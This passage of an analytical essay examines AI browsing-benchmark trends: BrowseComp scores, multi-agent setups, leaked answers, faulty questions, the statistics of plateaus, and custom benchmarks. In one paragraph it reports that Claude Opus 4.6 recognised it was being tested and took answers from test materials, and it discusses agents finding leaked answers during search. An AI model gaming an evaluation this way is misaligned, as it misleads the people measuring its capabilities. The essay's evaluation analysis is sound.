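Anthropic tested several ways of organising the agents. In a team, all agents see the full question, have the same tools and can message each other, and one of them coordinates the work. In another arrangement, a lead agent creates helpers and gives each a part of the job, and the helpers see only their own instructions. For the lighthouse question, one helper might go through goalkeepers while another searched library catalogues for cookbooks. Opus 4.8 scored 88.5% with a version of this arrangement in which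 the lead waits for its helpers to finish.

The most obvious benefit of using a team of agents is speed. A team of five copies of Opus 4.8, with one million tokens each, scored 85.4%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent with ten million. The difference in score is within the margin of error, but the team took a fifth of the time. The team was no faster on the easiest questions, probably because coordination took up the time saved by working in parallel. On questions that earlier Claude models had failed more than half the time, the median speedup was about threefold.

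The gain in accuracy seems to come partly from dividing the work among agents, as well as from a larger token allowance. Ten copies of Opus 5 scored 93.6%, 3.1 points above the best single agent in the same experiment. Each copy had a limit of one million tokens, so the team's combined limit was ten million, the same as the single agent's. But costs rose with the number of agents, so the team probably used more of its allowance than the single agent did. Several agents may help because each has its own context window and can pursue a separate idea without losing the others' work to a summary.

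Anthropic ran these group experiments on a pre-release configuration of Opus 5 and warns that they are useful for relative comparisons, not absolute ones, so comparing the 93.6% with other companies' results is slightly uncertain. The 9.3-point gap between that group score and the 84.3% for a single copy of Opus 4.8 is certainly not all due to improvement in the model. Opus 5 scored 6.5 points higher than Opus 4.8 with one agent and 5.1 points higher with the best group, though the groups were organised differently.

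### The flat stretch since April 2026

The best single-agent score rose steeply until April 2026 and then almost stopped rising. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 90.1% in April, and GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5% in September. With 1,266 questions, the standard error of this difference is about 1.15 points, and the 95% interval runs from −0.9 to +3.7. The latest increase, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, was 1.1 points, or about one standard error.

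Results for each question could make that last comparison more precise. GPT-5.6 Sol missed about 122 questions and GPT-6 Astra about 108. This net gain of 14 would pass the usual threshold for statistical significance only if the models differed on no more than about 50 questions, for example 32 that only Astra solved and 18 that only Sol solved. The two models would then have to share about 90 failures. This is possible, especially if many of the remaining questions are faulty, because every model should fail those.

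Comparing models within a single series gives a different result. The last column of the table below gives the proportional reduction in the share of questions failed.

| Comparison | Scores | Gain in points | Gain in standard errors | Cut in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December) to GPT-5.5 Pro (April) | 77.9 to 90.1 | 12.2 | 8.5 | 55% |
| GPT-5.5 (April) to GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 84.4 to 90.4 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 38% |
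| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) to GPT-6 Astra (September) | 90.4 to 91.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) to Opus 5 (July) | 84.3 to 90.8 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 41% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) to Mythos 5 (June) | 87.9 to 88.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April) to GPT-6 Astra (September) | 90.1 to 91.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 14% |

Two of these series made clear gains after April. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is probably the most reliable, because the same company ran both with maximum effort, ten million tokens and compaction at the same point. Failures fell by about two fifths in the two months between those models. The best score stayed nearly flat over the same period because these gains mostly brought cheaper models up to the level of GPT-5.5 Pro, a much more expensive version of GPT-5.5.

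Steel.dev lists GPT-5.5 Pro at $30 per million input tokens and $180 per million output tokens, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored about the same, at a promotional rate of $4 and $20. The price of an answer also depends on how many tokens each model uses, so these figures don't give the exact saving. Smaller models improved too. At the end of September, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence reported 84.0% for AREX-2, an open model with 27 billion parameters. GPT-5.5 had scored about the same in April.

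So the flat-score claim fits the best single-agent scores since April but not the GPT or Opus series over the same months. The slowdown claim has more support. The best model's failure rate fell by 55% in the four months to April and by only 14% in the next five. If the earlier pace had continued, the best score in September would have been about 96%. Unlike the HumanEval scores discussed earlier, these show a slowdown whether one counts questions passed or failed. But the April score is from a Pro model and the September score is from an ordinary one, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also sells a Pro version of GPT-6 Astra, but its launch table has no BrowseComp score for that version.

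### How much the ceiling matters

If some BrowseComp questions have wrong reference answers or can no longer be solved, the share of failures overstates how much a better model could still gain. The gap between the score and the ceiling, the highest score a model could achieve, is a better measure. The next table repeats the two comparisons at the top for three possible ceilings.

| Assumed ceiling | Avoidable failures in December, April and September | Cut from December to April | Cut from April to September |
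|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22.1, 9.9 and 8.5 points | 55% | 14% |
| 97% | 19.1, 6.9 and 5.5 points | 64% | 20% |
| 94% | 16.1, 3.9 and 2.5 points | 76% | 36% |

Progress slowed after April in every row, but the room left for improvement depends greatly on the ceiling. If the ceiling is 100%, the best models have been level for five months while failing more than 100 questions they could have answered, which would meet the strict definition of a plateau for the best single-agent score. If the ceiling is 94%, GPT-6 Astra would have only about 32 questions left to gain, and its small lead over GPT-5.5 Pro would be more than a third of what GPT-5.5 Pro had left to gain.

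The ceiling is unlikely to be much below 94%, because ten copies of Opus 5 working together reached 93.6%, even after Anthropic marked answers as wrong where its checks found that the agents had come across leaked ones. This lower bound could be slightly too high if the checks missed some leaks or the grader accepted some wrong answers. The result also shows that the ceiling is not the only reason single-agent scores are flat, since the ten copies together scored about two points higher than GPT-6 Astra did alone.

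Even so, BrowseComp is nearly saturated as a way to rank the best models. The five highest single-agent scores, from three companies, are within 1.4 points of each other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, covers two other tests under agentic search and has no BrowseComp section. Developers often drop a test that no longer separates their models, though a company could also leave out a disappointing score.

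Models with similar BrowseComp scores can still differ widely on other tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, compared with 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while their BrowseComp scores differed by 1.1 points. Models also have more room to improve at web search than a BrowseComp score of 91.5% suggests. The models tested in *LiveBrowseComp* scored 25 to 40 points lower on its questions about recent facts than on BrowseComp, although people needed similar effort for both.

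Unless per-question results are available for both models, the next single-agent model would need to score about 93.6% on BrowseComp for its lead over GPT-6 Astra to exceed the margin of error. If the highest achievable score is 94%, it would have to solve nearly every solvable question.

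## Audits of browsing tests: leaked answers, faulty questions and a changing web

A Blocksworld problem from PlanBench will have the same solutions in ten years, but a BrowseComp question depends on web pages that its writer doesn't control. In the lighthouse example, the school museum might take down its website, which would make one of the clues impossible to follow. A blogger might post the question with its answer, or a reader might find another keeper's daughter who fits every clue, so that the question would have two correct answers.

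### How each fault would distort a trend

Let T be the score a model would get on a faultless test and b the points that faults add or take away. The measured gain from an older model to a newer one is then

(T_new − T_old) + (b_new − b_old)

A fault that affects both models equally cancels out. It distorts the trend only if its effect grows or shrinks between the two tests.

| Fault | Effect on scores | What it could fake if it grows |
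|---|---|---|
| Answers appear on the web | Raises them | Progress |
| Models learn the relevant facts in training | Raises them | Progress in browsing |
| Pages vanish | Lowers them | A plateau |
| Reference answers are wrong or incomplete | Lowers them | A plateau near the top |
| The search engine changes | Either | Either |
| The grading model changes | Either | Either |
| Checks for leaked answers become stricter | Lowers them | A plateau |

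Wrong reference answers can distort a trend even if the test stays the same. They barely lower a weak model's score, because it would have failed most of those questions anyway, but a strong model loses credit for nearly all of them. The loss therefore grows as models improve, and scores level off below 100%.

### Anthropic's corrections for Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026, Anthropic lowered two BrowseComp scores for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved check found more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. According to an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor (2026), in a few runs the model recognised the test and got answers from test materials.

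For the best single-agent run, the new check flagged three more solutions. Anthropic marked them wrong without rerunning the questions, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. For the multi-agent run, the check flagged 11. Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran those questions. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Each correction changes the score by three questions out of 1,266, or 0.24 points. If Anthropic had marked all 11 multi-agent answers wrong, the score would have fallen by 0.87 points, so most of the flagged answers didn't depend on the leak. The corrected single-agent score may be slightly too low for the same reason.

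The gains between model generations are far larger. Opus 4.6 scored 20 points higher than Opus 4.5 when Anthropic compared them at the same average number of tokens. Opus 5 later beat Opus 4.8 by 6.5 points, and leaks could explain that gain only if they gave Opus 5 about 82 more correct answers than they gave Opus 4.8. The correction matters more at the top of the ranking, where GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by about 14 questions.

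The 0.24 points cover only the effect of leaks that the improved check caught and the original one missed, and they apply to one company's model. Differences in the harness may matter more than a few leaks. Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 with its reasoning mode switched off, because it scored higher that way, and summarised the record every 50,000 tokens, compared with 200,000 for later models. That makes the nearly equal scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 harder to interpret.

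### Blocking the source and running the questions again

Testers can measure how much a leak raises scores by blocking its source and repeating the affected questions. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Search-Time Data Contamination* with three search agents from the company Perplexity, whose interface lets testers exclude websites. They used Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science), all originally written for models without web access.

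The agents found copies of the tests, with answers, on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. They did so on about 3.4% of questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1% in SimpleQA and 2 to 4% in GPQA. When the group blocked the site and reran those questions, accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, the leak had added about half a point to the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam.

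The rerun matters because leaked questions may be easier or harder than the rest. On GPQA, the rerun showed that one of the agents had benefited from leaks, even though agents did no better on leaked questions than on others.

Blocking one site doesn't remove every leak. In another run, Han and colleagues allowed only pages published before each test's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search, so later pages had apparently helped. But some of those pages may have been legitimate sources, and the date filter relied on incomplete records.

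They recommend BrowseComp as a better test for search agents, but their results do not transfer directly to it. They also found that agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved pages from Hugging Face, possibly because the agents' tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews. If a company fixed that in its search tool, its agent's scores could rise even if the model had not improved.

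*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that leaks in medical tests varied widely with the search tool. On 100 questions from MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60% of them. Step Deep Research did so for 9%, and Valyu, which seems to search curated sources, for none. But Valyu found leaks for 78% of questions on another test, whose questions came from the medical articles that Valyu searches.

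Even a leak rate of 60% barely changed Gemini's score, which was 99% with search and 97% without. Leaks raise scores mainly on questions a model cannot already answer. On MedMCQA, an older test taken from Indian entrance exams, the agent Tongyi Deep Research found leaked answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Its accuracy on those questions was 19% just before it found the leaked answer and 79% on the next turn.

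Wang and colleagues estimate that scores are inflated by up to 4%, but they compared groups of questions and did not rerun the test. Their figure matches the gap between the agent's 24.8% accuracy on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and its 20.8% accuracy on those whose search results never pointed towards a copy of the test. The agent found a leaked answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most two points to its score. The rest of the gap probably comes from chance or from differences in difficulty.

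### BrowseComp-Plus and its fixed set of documents

Using a fixed collection of documents keeps changes to the web from affecting the test. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built such a collection, *BrowseComp-Plus*, for 830 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked it to find web pages supporting every clue. It failed for 124 questions. For another 137, they could not download at least one of the pages, partly because o3 had invented some addresses. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005 questions and looking for missing evidence, and they approved 830.

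To make the search difficult, the group also collected pages that looked relevant but didn't support the answer. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones, and a Google search for each supplied the distracting pages. The full collection has 100,195 documents, with an average of 6 supporting and 76 distracting ones per question. Every model can search the same documents with the same tool, so a test rerun a year later has the same conditions.

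The group compared several search tools. BM25, an older method, ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural network, turns texts into lists of numbers and matches them by meaning. Each search returned the beginnings of five documents. These are the shares of questions that some of the models answered correctly:

| Model | With BM25 | With Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Gain from the better tool |
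|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 | 6.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 | 20.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0 | 28.7 | 9.6 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 | 14.2 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 | 14.2 |

Replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 while keeping the same search tool added 35 to 41 points, roughly twice as much as a better search tool added for either model. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents instead of having it search, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, so its main problem was finding the evidence. With the better tool, GPT-4.1 retrieved only 37% of the supporting documents in about 9 searches per question, while GPT-5 retrieved 79% in about 22. Much of GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4.1 was in searching more persistently and choosing better queries.

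The choice of search tool still affects scores enough to distort a trend. GPT-5's 14.2-point difference between the two tools is slightly larger than the whole rise in the best single-agent BrowseComp score from December 2025 to September 2026. Developers' own search engines probably differ less than these two tools, because nobody would choose BM25 alone for a frontier agent. But if a company improves its search engine between two releases, part of the gain it reports will come from the engine.

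Scores also depend on how much work a model does per question. With the better search tool, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 24.9% at its low reasoning setting and 42.9% at its high one. *FineVerify* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raised GPT-5-mini's score on 200 of the questions from 49.5% to 70.0% by allowing up to 16 attempts and checking each candidate answer against every clue.

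A collection of 100,000 documents is tiny compared with the web. When Chen and colleagues added almost 9.7 million more, Qwen3-32B's score with the better tool fell from 10.4% to 7.1%. They tried this with only two weak models, so the effect on a frontier model is unclear. Researchers still use BrowseComp-Plus, and *CORE* (2026) also includes a version with the same questions and a collection of 553 million documents.

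Freezing the documents doesn't stop models from learning the answers in training. *LiveBrowseComp* tested this on BrowseComp-Plus with six models, again allowing four attempts per question. The models averaged 26.1% without tools, but only 6.2% when they could search a collection with all the supporting documents removed. The distracting pages evidently led them away from answers they could have given from memory.

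This is an extreme version of what happens when pages disappear from the web. It suggests that when evidence is missing, a model can also fail questions it could have answered without searching. But a real BrowseComp question would rarely lose all its evidence at once, and models that recently scored above 90% can have lost only a small share of questions this way.

### How many questions are faulty

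Nobody seems to have published a count of wrong or unanswerable questions in the original BrowseComp. The closest figure comes from Zhao and colleagues, who found 10 errors in their sample of 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions. A model broke each question into separate requirements and checked possible answers against them, then people reviewed the suspicious cases and confirmed the errors.

That is 5% of the sample, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 9%. If no model could get credit for a faulty question, the highest possible score would be 95%, or between about 91% and 97% allowing for sampling error.

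But models can get credit for some of the faulty questions. One question asks for the film discussed in an article whose author once won an architecture medal. The medal winner was a different person with the same name, but the model still gave the expected answer, *The Little Mermaid*, so this fault doesn't lower the highest possible score. Another question asks for a video game player's previous team. Three teams are correct, but the answer key listed only one, so a model that picked one of the three at random would be marked right a third of the time.

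There are also reasons to think the ceiling is lower. The method finds only faults that show up in the model's own answers and checks, so it could miss some. The original test also includes the 436 questions that BrowseComp-Plus left out, some of which Chen and colleagues excluded because the questions had problems. Most of the 436 are probably sound, since o3's failure to find a page is weak evidence that a question is faulty.

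Questions of this type can easily have more than one correct answer. *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), a Chinese counterpart, used several AI agents to attempt its 404 candidate questions, then checked whether any other answers fit. It rejected 115 questions, or 28%, as ambiguous. Faults cannot be nearly that common in the English test, since the team of ten Claude Opus 5 agents missed only about 81 of its 1,266 questions, or 6.4%.

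Grading errors are probably rare. Zhao and colleagues compared the grades given by their grading model, GPT-5.4-mini, with human grades on 200 answers from their experiments and found one disagreement. With a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as 2.8%, which is more than the gap between the leading models. The errors would affect a comparison only if they favored one model, as they might if two companies used graders of different strictness.

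These figures are consistent with a ceiling of roughly 94 to 98%, though the upper end depends on a guess about how many faulty questions still earn credit. Anthropic could narrow the range by having people check the 81 or so questions that its ten agents missed. Private questions would prevent many leaks but could also have faulty answer keys.

If the ceiling is 94%, the flat scores since April are what saturation would produce. If it is 98%, GPT-6 Astra is still about 82 questions below it. A better model could then show a clear lead, so the case for a real plateau in single-agent scores would be stronger.

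## Custom benchmarks as a way to track progress

A custom benchmark is a test that a person or group builds for its own use, usually from private or freshly generated tasks. Outsiders cannot correct BrowseComp's answer key and have little say in how developers run the test, but the builder of a custom benchmark knows the answers, chooses the models, and can run an old model and a new one in the same week with the same tools. Most custom benchmarks are small, though, so real progress can easily look like a plateau.

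### Private questions, generators and favourite prompts

Kagi, a subscription search engine, ranks language models on questions that it keeps off the web. A reader quoted three of them in the discussion under *Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. In one, the model must name the capital of Finland, but answer "Oslo" if the name begins with H and "Helsinki" otherwise, so a model that recites the familiar answer gets it wrong. Keeping the questions private makes it unlikely that high scores come from memorised answers, which remains possible on public leaderboards. The secrecy is imperfect because companies receive the questions, though not the answers, whenever Kagi tests their models.

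A generator is a program that writes new tasks on demand, like the one that produced the 360 planning problems in the study by Corrêa and colleagues. Because the tasks are new, nobody can have already published their solutions. The benchmark's builder can also make the tasks larger once models solve the current ones, so scores need not get stuck near 100%.

MirrorCode, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI developed with METR, applies a similar idea to existing software. The model gets a program's documentation and a copy it can run, but not the source code, and has to write a new program that behaves identically. The targets range from tiny utilities to programs of about 100,000 lines. When Epoch discussed the benchmark on its podcast, the best models had rebuilt a program of about 16,000 lines but had not finished the largest ones. The size of the largest program a model can rebuild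 gives a concrete measure of progress between models.

Many people rely on a few favourite prompts. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) mentions one from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly gets wrong. In another, the user wants to get a car cleaned at a nearby car wash, and some models suggest walking there. Such prompts can reveal a specific weakness that an average score hides, and the user can read the whole answer to see what went wrong.

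Custom benchmarks are poor evidence about trends. Suppose an older model solves a prompt half the time and a newer one solves it 80% of the time. If each gets one try, there is a 50% chance that both succeed or both fail, and a 10% chance that only the older one succeeds. People also tend to collect prompts that current models fail and drop them once a model succeeds, so the collection always consists of failures. According to Epoch AI, trick questions that models fail are becoming harder to find. On SimpleBench, a systematic collection of such questions, models had come close to the average human score by May 2026.

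### How public tests lose their use

Public benchmarks often stop distinguishing between the best models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, first posted in February 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks, most of them from developers' own reports. It calls a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest that seems achievable, and stagnated if only the first condition holds.

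To measure this, they take the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the standard error of the difference between them. The saturation index is then

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

The index is 1 when the five models have equal scores and falls towards 0 as the gaps between their scores grow. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, the study's threshold for high saturation, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above.

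The count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. They replaced the number of questions with its square root so that very large tests would not dominate, which means that a test with 10,000 questions counts as if it had 100. The five best single-agent scores on BrowseComp, which was not in the study, run from 90.1% to 91.5%. These scores give a saturation index of 0.96 (very high) with the square root, but 0.23 (low) with all 1,266 questions. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions for the benchmarks in their study, only 18% stayed in the same category, although the ranking from most to least saturated changed little.

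The index also uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so it cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation. A benchmark on which five models all score 30% would count as highly saturated. And because the index compares models at one moment, progress has not necessarily plateaued on the 29 saturated benchmarks. Five models can have similar scores and all be far better than last year's models.

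Hiding the test data did not seem to reduce saturation, since the 8 private benchmarks were about as saturated as the 52 public ones. But with only 8 private benchmarks, the difference in saturation rates has a margin of error of nearly 40 percentage points, so even a large benefit could have gone unnoticed. Even a private benchmark will saturate if models learn to do its tasks.

Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two, but the trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Larger benchmarks were also less saturated, but this follows partly from the formula, because having more questions reduces the standard error.

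Epoch AI argues that the usual recipe for a reasoning test no longer works. In that recipe, the tasks are text only, take an expert several hours at most, are easy to grade, and are ones on which experts still beat the models. The science test GPQA fits the recipe and lasted about two years. Epoch suggests that designers give up at least one of the four features:

- Use images as well as text. Epoch's staff laid out the parts of an IKEA product and asked models at which step of the manual each part first appears. The best models got about 40% right.
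- Make the tasks longer, for example with a series of games in which a player has to improve, or with very large software projects.
- Accept answers that are hard to grade. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same rules as the students'.
- Set tasks that no human can do yet, such as unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a program can check.

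Such tests take more time and money, but the IKEA test shows that a small group can still find unsolved tasks. Epoch AI also says on its podcast that a saturated benchmark is still useful because it establishes that models can now do that kind of task.

### A procedure for tracking models

The order of these steps matters, because decisions made after seeing the scores are easy to bend towards the answer one expected.

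1. Write down what would count as a plateau. The statement should name the period, the models and the smallest gain that matters, say five points in a year. If the whole 95% interval for the gain lies below five points, that is a plateau. If it includes both zero and five, the result is undecided. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses limits fixed in advance in this way. Dated statements also make errors visible. In January 2026 the author of the blog Planned Obsolescence published forecasts for the year, and about a month later called those for software engineering much too conservative.

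2. Choose tasks that a program can check. This is possible even in some messy fields. A security engineer in the LessWrong discussion makes a model name the faulty line of code and supply an input that triggers it. A program then confirms that the input really reaches that line.

3. Leave room above the best current score. Epoch AI recommends trying a few of the hardest tasks before building the rest. Even so, models had solved many of MirrorCode's early tasks before its release. A test on which every model scores zero is just as uninformative as one on which they all score 100%.

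4. Keep the tasks private. *Against credulous AI hype* warns that developers' training data often resemble test questions even when the solutions are secret. Privacy therefore protects against memorised answers but not against practice on similar tasks.

5. Rerun old models beside new ones. Last year's stored score may reflect a different search engine, prompt or grader.

6. Fix the harness and the token budget for the main comparison, then vary them once for all models. If a better prompt or a doubled budget helps the new model much more than the old one, the main comparison understated the progress. It is tempting to reduce the models' randomness setting to get steadier scores, but Miller advises against this because it changes the behaviour under test and can even increase the error.

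7. Repeat the runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and concluded that reported gains of two or three points may be noise. The number of repeats needed varies, since *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) found that stability depends on both the difficulty of the tasks and the model. Running one model twice, as if it were two models, shows how large a difference can arise by chance.

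8. Publish the failures, including tasks that no model solved and comparisons that found nothing. Other people can then check whether a model failed because of a broken task. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many frequently failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified had tests that rejected correct solutions.

### How many tasks are enough

Suppose a custom benchmark has 50 tasks. Last year's best model solved 35 and this year's solves 39, a rise from 70% to 78%. The standard error of the difference is about 9 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −9 to +25 points. Even if the new model is truly eight points better, a 50-task benchmark would show a statistically significant gain only about 15% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a gain, the new model would have to be about 21 points better.

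Two equal scores are no more conclusive. If both models solved 37 or 38 of the 50 tasks, the new one could still be up to 17 points better. If a plateau is defined as a gain no larger than measurement error, it is therefore easier to find one with a smaller test. Setting the smallest gain that matters before testing avoids this problem.

The number of tasks each model needs follows from

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

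where p₁ and p₂ are the two true success rates. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. For a rise from 72.5% to 77.5%, the formula gives about 1,200 tasks. Comparing the models task by task cuts this to about 590 if their results correlate at 0.5.

| True scores | Gain in points | Tasks needed, separate scores | Tasks needed, compared task by task |
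|---|---|---|---|
| 73.5% to 76.5% | 3 | 3,300 | 1,600 |
| 72.5% to 77.5% | 5 | 1,200 | 590 |
| 70% to 80% | 10 | 290 | 150 |
| 65% to 85% | 20 | 70 | 36 |

Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, because in his example 969 are enough to detect a three-point gain. But that example assumes that a model's answers don't vary from run to run. With the amount of variation he assumes elsewhere, and one answer per question, detecting the same gain would take about 3,900 questions. Asking each question several times can partly make up for having too few questions. In another of his examples, the smallest gain that a 198-question test can detect falls from 13.2 points with one answer per question to 7.5 points with ten. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* finds that in real comparisons, when both models answer the same questions, variation between a model's repeated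 answers usually contributes more error than the choice of questions.

Public leaderboards can also rank one model above another without enough evidence that it is better. When *evalci* reanalysed a comparison of several models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) finds that close ranks on agent tests often do not establish which system is better.

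### BrowseComp-Small and the cost of precision

Few groups can afford to run thousands of long tasks. Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof (2025) found the full BrowseComp too expensive for academic groups. Their paper, *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, introduces a smaller version called BrowseComp-Small, with 60 questions for developing an agent and another 60 for validating it. They used it to improve an open-source search agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model.

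The improved agent answered six of the 60 validation questions correctly, while the original agent and Anthropic's and Google's research agents answered none. An exact test gives a 3% probability of a difference this large arising by chance, so the improvement is probably real. But its size is very uncertain, since six out of 60 is consistent with a true score from 5% to 20%. The other three agents may not be equally weak, because an agent with a true score of 5% would get zero about one time in 22. The commercial agents also often wrote long reports, although the test requires short answers.

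The improved agent answered 12 of the 60 development questions, twice as many as in validation. Allabadi and colleagues say they may have tuned it too closely to the development set. The difference could also be chance, because the 10-point gap has a standard error of 6.5 points.

To see which changes had helped, the researchers removed each of three components in turn and ran the agent on 20 validation questions. The score fell from five correct answers to one, one and zero. The paper takes these drops as confirmation that every component was critical, but none of them is statistically significant in an exact question-by-question test. The starting score of five is also odd, because the agent had solved only six questions in the full set of 60. A random sample of 20 would have only about a 1% chance of including five of those six, so the agent probably gave different answers when the researchers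 ran it again.

Each question also had a time limit of 210 seconds, which 15 of the 60 validation questions reached. If a better model had failed on the same questions, the limit might have been the reason.

A 60-question set such as BrowseComp-Small costs about one twenty-first as much to run as the full BrowseComp, but its margins of error are 4.6 times as wide. On the full test, Claude Opus 5 led Opus 4.8 by 6.5 points, or five standard errors. On 60 questions, the same lead would have been about one standard error. BrowseComp-Small was good enough to compare an agent that solves almost nothing with one that solves a few questions, but it could not have detected Opus 5's lead, which is one of the clearest recent gains.

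Repeating an agent test can cost more than building it. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) studied 27 separate series of harness revisions on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games. Running every version once more would have cost $16,130, so running each one ten times instead of once would have added about $145,000. The paper estimates that 27 series were enough to detect an average gain of about 6.5 points, and that detecting a three-point gain would take about 126 series. Someone with a small budget will therefore do better to compare models a year or more apart than to test every release.

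### When custom and public scores disagree

The best-known report of a flat custom benchmark is the LessWrong essay by Dean Valentine, whose company uses language models to find security flaws in large codebases. In the version on the company's website, *On Recent AI Model Progress*, Valentine (2025) writes that switching from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet greatly improved the results in 2024. The next version of Sonnet brought a minor gain, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet brought a smaller one. No other new model, including OpenAI's reasoning models, made a significant difference, while scores on SWE-bench and other public tests kept rising. Founders of other start-ups told him much the same about their own products.

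He gives no scores or number of tasks, so nobody can calculate how large a gain his benchmark could have missed. He also writes that the benchmark had begun to saturate with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the results may be flat because there was little room for improvement. However, saturation cannot explain why his developers' ability to find new bugs had not improved much either.

Weak prompting is a plausible explanation too. The security engineer from the LessWrong discussion had seen the same pattern, but his team had not yet adapted its prompts to OpenAI's reasoning models and did not know whether the models or the prompts caused it. Valentine's models also kept reporting merely possible problems even when told to report only serious ones. A model could therefore have become better at understanding code without producing more useful reports.

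Kagi's private questions gave a different result for the same period. In February 2025, GPT-4.5 scored 69.35% and GPT-4o 48.39%. The reader who quoted these scores inferred that there were at least 62 questions. If there were exactly 62, GPT-4.5's 21-point lead is about 2.4 standard errors, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ten-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet is only about one. Both reports can be accurate, because models were evidently getting better at short, tricky questions, which need far less context than a security review.

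Training aimed at public tests could widen such a gap without any cheating. An employee of Google DeepMind wrote in the discussion that the company tries hard to keep test answers out of its training data, but that it does work to raise its scores on notable benchmarks and probably overfits to some extent. *AI in 2025* likewise argues that models improved at what developers had optimised them for, but not hugely at anything else. A commenter under *Are the AI labs just cheating?*, another copy of the essay, adds that training for a test can make a model better at that kind of task. The gains on public tests would then be real but narrow. The best way to check this is to test models on fresh tasks of the same kind and then on tasks of a different kind. The best score on fresh planning problems rose steeply, so leaked answers cannot fully explain progress on such tests.

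METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a related gap. The people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the automatic tests. Maintainers are inconsistent judges. They approved only 68% of human solutions that the projects had already accepted, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Even after METR adjusted for this, the acceptance rate was about 24 points below the test score. It also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, although the evidence for this is weaker.

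Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* goes further and argues that acceptance has not improved since early 2025. But the data cover only five models, too few to tell whether acceptance is flat or rising slowly. METR also notes that, unlike human developers, the agents could not revise their work after feedback, and it does not claim to have found a fundamental limit.

A restrictive harness can also hide a change in the rate of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three measures around the arrival of reasoning models but stayed steady on a fourth, based on the coding test WeirdML V2. That test allows five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch could have missed a speed-up.

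Clear cases of the reverse, where scores rise on a custom test but stay flat on public ones, are harder to find. The closest is a robot test that Anthropic ran twice, described in Import AI (2026). In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could do none of the tasks with a four-legged robot by itself, and people working with the model needed 181 minutes for the whole set. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 completed all but one of the tasks alone in under ten minutes. Opus 4.7 did worse than its predecessor on BrowseComp, but that comparison starts from a different model, so the two results don't contradict each other. The robot test is small and Anthropic ran it on its own models, but a change from no tasks to nearly all of them is too large to be noise.

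## Trends across many tests and in work outside them

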